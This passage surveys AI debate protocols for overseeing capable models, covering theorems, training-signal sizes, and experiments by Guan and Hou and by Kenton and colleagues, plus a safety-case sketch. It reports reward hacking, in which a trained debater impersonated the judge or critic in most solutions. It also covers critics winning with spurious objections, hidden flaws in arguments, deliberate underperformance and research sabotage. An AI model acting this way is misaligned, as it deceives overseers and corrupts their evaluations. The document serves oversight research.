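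Suppose every vote in the three-level tree goes 66 to 33. A false output then requires at least 4,913 wrong answers among all 970,299 leaves, or about 0.5%. The verifier needs about 900 questions to catch it 99% of the time. Sampling debate needs only 268 because Bob gives no weight to subclaims that Alice does not rely on, whereas the verifier samples all leaves equally. Li and colleagues describe robustness as the special case of their condition in which every answer gets the same weight.

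Chen and colleagues assume that the true computation is robust. If it isn't, a cheating prover can change a few crucial answers, and the verifier will probably never see them. In sampling debate, Bob measures how fragile Alice's answers are, so he doesn't have to assume they are robust.

A single prover must also carry out the entire computation, while Alice works only on the branches that Bob picks. The verifier needs a complete description of the computation from the start, which he lacks when a model improvises its argument. Chen and colleagues' open problems include tasks that nobody knows how to describe this way.

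The protocol is secure against cheating only if the prover cannot break the cryptography. Other protocols by Chen and colleagues are secure even against provers with unlimited computation, but they require much more work from the verifier. The verifier's running time includes a term proportional to ε times the number of questions times the depth of the computation, so a more robust computation takes more time to verify even though it needs fewer questions. The rewinding method of Guan and colleagues removes this term after a one-time preparation and uses no cryptography. They prefer to avoid cryptography partly because AI systems may weaken the assumptions behind it, and they cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that reportedly weaken them for a widely used family of codes.

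Even then, the verifier saves time only on large computations. In the handwritten-digit test by Guan and colleagues, checking was faster than running the computation directly only above about seven million oracle calls, and took an eighth of the time at 67 million. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run at the largest sizes. The protocol reduces the verifier's questions much more than his time, so it suits cases where each question takes up a person's attention.

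If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, Chen and colleagues' protocol needs neither robustness nor a second debater. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It encodes the answers in another polynomial F, commits to both, and proves that the computation reaches the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u and asks the oracle only whether its answer to G(u) equals F(u). If even one answer in F were false, F would differ from the polynomial the oracle produces, and the two would almost certainly differ at a random point, as in Shamir's proof.

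One question is enough here, well below the ρ^d bound, even if every answer is crucial, because the oracle's answers at different points constrain each other. A human judge's answers don't constrain each other in this way. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn, which might include some kinds of human judgement, but they have no protocol for that case.

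### When the judge does Bob's work himself

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that any debate whose honest Bob is efficient can be turned into a single-prover proof. The verifier runs the honest Bob's program, passes its messages to Alice, and then gives the judge's verdict. An honest Alice convinces the verifier because she can beat any Bob, and a lying Alice fails because the honest Bob defeats her. The verifier's running time and number of questions are each the sum of the judge's and Bob's.

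They use this to show that debate cannot, in general, keep confidential data such as medical records hidden from the opponent and the judge. The argument also shows how much the second AI system contributes in each protocol. In full-transcript debate, Bob recomputes everything. With the million-question program, a judge who took over Bob's part would have to ask people up to 1,048,576 questions, the same number as running the program without debate. Full-transcript debate saves the judge those questions only because the opponent is honest and can predict human answers.

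In sampling debate, Bob solves a linear program and draws a random number, without having to predict anything. For a majority vote, a person with a calculator could do both, so the judge can take over Bob's part and still ask only 293 questions. For arguments that aren't fragile, this removes the need to assume that one of two models is honest, which Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid. Sampling doesn't work for fragile arguments, so this doesn't contradict the theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover proof works for every oracle computation. A capable AI opponent would still be useful, since one that recognizes the flawed paper at each split catches the lie in a single debate.

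Chiesa and colleagues describe another way around that theorem that also works for fragile arguments. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. The prover collects the signed answers, runs the computation on them, and gives a short proof that the computation accepts and every signature is valid. To use a false answer, the prover would have to forge a signature. The verifier needs only the key for checking signatures from the oracle, but he has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

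This works well for a database or a laboratory instrument, where answers are easy to get but hard to prove genuine. It does not reduce the work of human judges, because the prover needs a signed answer to every question in the computation, and people would have to answer them all. An AI system's prediction of a person's answer cannot replace that answer, because the person has not signed it.

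## Whether the bounds hold for trained language models

The theorems about these protocols concern strategies that someone could in principle write down. A language model instead learns its strategy through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to favor behavior that earned more reward in past attempts. The table lists each part of the theorem for prover–estimator debate and what training must add to it.

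| What the theorem states or assumes | What training has to supply |
|---|---|
| For every fixed Alice there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her from profiting by lying | Weight updates that find this Bob without knowing the true answers |
| One available model can answer every subclaim in Alice's tree | A single model that has learned all these answers, including what people will say about the final claims |
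| Bob responds to an Alice who has already committed | A Bob who keeps up while Alice changes |
| An honest Alice earns about 1/ρ^(d+1) more on average than one who always lies | Enough debates for such a small difference to affect the weights |

To apply their bounds to trained models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise developers to use standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, but no proof of convergence covers large neural networks. They also say developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, because she would earn less than a known threshold if she lied often. This check works only if Bob plays close to optimally. In the prime-number example, a lying Alice earned 1.7 times the honest payoff against a Bob who treated the four ranges as independent.

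### Finding a strategy that exists

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory assumes both sides already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this. In each round, a Proposer answers a question, a Responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the correct answer, and Lechner and colleagues count the Proposer's wrong answers.

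In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round, and the Proposer can choose between two arguments. If it uses the sound one, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever the Responder says, but if it uses the other, the judge adopts the answer the Responder points to. The Proposer doesn't know the answer or which argument is sound, so it starts with one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random and switches only after a loss.

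The Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument a quarter of the time. If the Responder contests every answer, the Proposer loses, changes its choice, and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it settles on the truth. If the Responder accepts every answer, the Proposer never loses and never changes its choice, so the average number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the number of rounds.

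The usual objective allows this compliant Responder because it asks each debater to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. The Responder's worst case is a Proposer who always has the right answer and the sound argument. Every Responder loses every round against that Proposer, so all Responders count as equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose not counting rounds the Responder could not have won, and prove that the debaters' remaining losses then bound the number of wrong answers. But in another of their examples, two opposed debaters who follow this objective can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake.

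These examples show what an objective permits, but they don't predict what training will produce. A Responder trained by reinforcement learning would get more reward as soon as it tried contesting a weak argument, but one that settles on agreeing with Alice early in training may not try this.

Judging errors also cause more mistakes than one might expect. In a further example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge never errs, however long they train. If the judge misjudges 100 rounds on average, every pair of debaters makes at least 150 mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, 100 false labels cause little more than 100 mistakes in the long run. Buhl and colleagues expected judges' random errors to average out over many debates. Lechner and colleagues designed their examples to be hard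 to learn from, so the examples don't refute that expectation, but debaters who see only verdicts can't directly tell when one is wrong.

### The size of the training signal

With ρ = 4 and d = 3 splits, an honest Alice earns 1/256 per debate against an accurate Bob, and a lying Alice earns about zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that about ρ^d debates, or 64 here, are enough for a non-trivial training signal. They contrast this with the 2018 game, in which a Bob who picks subclaims at random needs about q^d debates to find the flaw once.

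Seeing a lie punished once is easier than establishing that lying earns less on average. With Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only the range of the payoffs, the second task takes a number of debates proportional to the inverse square of the difference in average payoff, or ρ^(2d+2). The last column of the table was calculated from the published payoffs and does not come from the paper. Both counts leave out constants.

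| Splits (d), with ρ = 4 | Honest payoff | Debates by the authors' figure, ρ^d | Debates by Hoeffding's inequality, ρ^(2d+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/256 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 1/4,096 | 1,024 | 17 million |
| 10 | 1/4.2 million | 1 million | 1.8 × 10^13 |

With its constants included, the inequality requires about 2.8 million debates at three splits to distinguish an average of 1/256 from an average of zero with 95% confidence, because a single payoff can range from about −1.33 to +1.33. Fewer debates are usually enough, since most payoffs are much smaller. In the prime-number example, if Alice lies and says "too low" at every stage, her payoffs have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the same confidence takes about 14,000 debates. If instead neither debater can do better than even odds on the last claim, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the number rises to about 177,000.

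In reinforcement learning, every debate changes the weights a little, without a statistical test before each update, and small changes in the same direction add up. But other incentives are stronger than the incentive to be honest. Suppose Alice finds a phrasing that wins her one extra human verdict in a hundred at the end of the debate. This is worth 0.01 per debate, more than twice what she gains by being honest, so training will favour the phrasing well before it favours the truth.

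The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues gives a clearer signal. An honest Alice who makes no mistakes never loses, so a single loss is evidence of a lie, and ρ^d is the right order of magnitude. With a simple combining rule, Bob only draws random numbers and needs no training, so Alice would learn against an opponent who stays the same.

### What the theorists advise

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make three recommendations for experiments, one of which is to give the debaters different jobs. In most earlier experiments, the debaters differed only in who spoke first. Instead, Alice should propose and defend a solution while Bob looks for flaws and judges how plausible her evidence is. This suits open-ended tasks, where someone has to produce a solution before there is anything to debate.

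Bob should also state explicit probabilities. A developer can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability the model gives to "true" as its next word. Alice and Bob could both give probabilities for each step of an argument this way, and the developer could compare them.

Estimating Bob's probabilities by counting his answers may be too imprecise when the payoffs are small. In the prime-number example, Bob's correct probability for the last claim is 63/64. If he estimates it from 1,000 samples, he is off by about 0.003 on average. If Alice knows the correct probability, she can say whether his estimate is too high or too low and earn that amount, because the last stage has a stake of 1. This is nearly as much as the 0.0039 she would earn by being honest. Using 100,000 samples cuts the error to a tenth but needs a hundred times as much computation.

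The third recommendation, which follows from the order of play in a Stackelberg equilibrium, is that developers update Bob several times for each update to Alice. Alice then learns from debates in which Bob's play is close to his best reply to her, so she has less chance to exploit weaknesses that his training would soon remove.

Brown-Cohen and Irving thought the protocol as written might be too restrictive for a working training algorithm, and they called designing one the biggest empirical question. They wanted experiments to keep the protocol's main features, such as letting Alice choose the next subclaim and rewarding her for naming the direction of Bob's inconsistency. The proof uses the true answers to construct Bob, but experiments would have to rely on his payoffs instead.

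### A small test of prover–estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models and reinforcement learning. They used multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of several thousand words. Each debate starts from the claim that a particular option is correct, and the prover and estimator then take turns as in the protocol. The stronger models GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replace the human judge, checking the last claim several times and taking a majority vote.

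Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion weights. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. After every iteration, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to reduce its *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for a constant answer of 50%. After every fifth iteration, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. They rewarded the prover for raising subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers. This setup followed all three of the theorists' recommendations.

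The estimator hardly learned. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The worst scores were slightly better than the worst in a control run on 300 held-out questions, in which neither model learned. Some perfect scores in the control run came from debates in which the estimator had not given a valid probability.

The prover changed even less. Its average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs barely moved further from the original model's during training. Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Llama models with three and eight billion weights did no better. The largest took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 iterations.

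In a sample debate from the three-billion-weight model, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator's probabilities were near 50% at every level, although its prompt included the whole passage.

Guan and Hou match these failures to the theory's assumptions. The estimator did not become accurate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims above them, the prover did not respond to its incentives, and the rewards from the judge's verdicts were only weakly related to correctness. The problems made each other worse. Incoherent subclaims are hard to judge, so the estimator learned from noisy labels, and the prover then had no consistent errors to exploit. They call this a mismatch between incentives and optimization and say it is structural, not a result of the small scale.

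### How far the test reaches

The experiment cannot support that last claim. Each prover was updated once every five iterations, so the smallest received at most 20 updates and the largest about 24. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning. Their abstract describes agents converging to strategies that exploit the estimator, which doesn't fit a prover that barely changed.

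The experiments mostly tested whether training can find the strategies in the theorem, and at this scale it did not. They also tested whether the prover can split a claim at all. The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that the answers to the subclaims determine the answer to the claim. A model that writes unrelated subclaims violates this assumption, and no payoff rule can help it until it learns to write better ones.

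Guan and Hou scored their estimator against the true answers to subclaims, which the stronger models supplied. This gave it an advantage over the theorem's Bob, whose only reward is the opposite of Alice's payoff, and those answers would not be available in a debate about a question that nobody can check. But the estimator was also at a disadvantage because it was another copy of the same small model, while the theorem's Bob consults Alice many times for every estimate and needs far more computation than she does. The estimator's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the theorem's bound on Bob's size is realistic.

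The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments, since Guan and Hou built no questions with hidden flaws and did not measure whether the prover concealed any. They describe two baselines, a single model that answers directly and a debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but report no results for either. Without those results, a reader cannot tell whether the estimator caused the failure or whether models of this size would have failed at any form of debate.

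Guan and Hou suggest starting the next attempt with final claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, so that the rewards become reliable. They would then select coherent splits, train the estimator on them until its probabilities are accurate, and only then train the two models together, updating the estimator many times per prover update. Tests with hidden flaws would come last.

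In a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that experiments on overseeing capable AI systems had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he wanted datasets designed to provoke them. Barnes replied that she preferred well-trained judges who engage deeply, and a standard of reliability as high as the one in her own experiments.

### Debate training on a larger scale

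Other groups have trained more capable models on simpler forms of debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Alice writes a solution, Bob writes one critique, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is her share of the votes and Bob's is the rest. One model plays both Alice and Bob. The models don't split claims or state probabilities, so the experiment tests whether a second debater helps in training, not the protocols of the last few sections.

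Without Bob, Alice learned *reward hacking*, which means getting more reward from the judge without doing the task better. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the correct answers for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up after its peak. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded her directly for correct answers.

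The result depended on a word limit that is not part of any theorem. In early runs, Bob's critiques kept getting longer until he won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which fixed the problem but left him less room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training probably teaches debaters to exploit the judge by default. The theorems rule this out by assuming a judgement oracle, which gives the same answer however a debater presents the question.

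Two findings bear on how the prover and estimator might train together. Alice did no better against fixed critics than with no critic, which supports the advice to keep updating Bob. Kenton and colleagues also matched each debater against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training. Both debaters improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling through strategies.

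They also trained Bob separately on solutions whose correctness they knew. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the truth. An estimator never has to persuade anyone, so his success at classifying is mildly encouraging for prover–estimator debate. But he learned from true labels for whole solutions, while the protocol requires him to estimate probabilities for subclaims without true labels.

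Bob's incentives also affect whether the bounds hold. In one version of the prompt, Kenton and colleagues told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended only on the votes against Alice. He conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. In prover–estimator debate, the rising stakes penalise denying a correct answer more than accepting it. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the difference is 3/256 of the final stake, and it is unclear whether a penalty that small would have changed his behaviour.

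Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) went less well. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, which the starting model could already solve. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debaters trained in 2024 by playing against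 themselves raised the judge's accuracy by about 4% on QuALITY, the dataset Guan and Hou used.

None of these experiments measures the honest debater's overhead. Kenton and colleagues report that debate training needed more steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because they cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions. Separate models for the two roles would have doubled the memory for weights. The theorems instead bound how much computation Bob needs to stop a given Alice from profiting by lying. Measuring this would require holding Alice fixed, giving Bob increasing amounts of computation, and recording where her gains disappear, for arguments of different widths and depths. Among these groups, only Guan and Hou scored probabilities on subclaims, and those probabilities did not improve.

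The largest use of a debate-like method is in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao and colleagues, 2025), a model for writing proofs, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The method lacks guarantees like those of the debate protocols, and it deals with proofs, the kind of argument that suits those protocols least. The critic has to find the actual error, as Bob did in the 2018 game. This is practical for proofs, which is a reason to think that a capable critic can often find mistakes in them, as Barnes had suggested, but it is not evidence about deliberately hidden flaws.

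Pfau expects language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to questions whose answers nobody can check. He thinks debate is then worth using if it makes this carry-over more reliable at a cost developers will accept.

### Where the guarantee fits in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the system to be honest and continues training it during use. The four claims in their argument are that the system has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game implies it is mostly honest, that it stays honest while in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

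The setting has to tolerate errors, because Theorem 6.2 with ε = 0.01 allows Alice to answer up to 5% of the questions wrongly even when both debaters play nearly as well as they can. The theorem doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so a company would need to be sure that no single error could do serious harm, or use a protocol with a guarantee for each question, such as sampling.

The first part depends entirely on training. For ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and three splits, the theorem requires each player's average payoff to be within 0.00004 of the best it could achieve, even though the payoff from a single debate can exceed 1. Nobody knows how to confirm that a trained model is that close to its best. A debater might have a better strategy that training never tried, so Buhl and colleagues also require guarantees about exploration.

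The model might avoid such a strategy on purpose. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild version of this test by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the same peak as without it. In some early answers, she said that she was supposed to be wrong. Kenton and colleagues did not test models that had learned to mislead without being told to, and left that for future work.

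The theorems alone don't establish the second part either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their protocol does not address systematic errors in human judgement or information hidden in the choice of subclaims, and that the safety case has many more gaps to fill.
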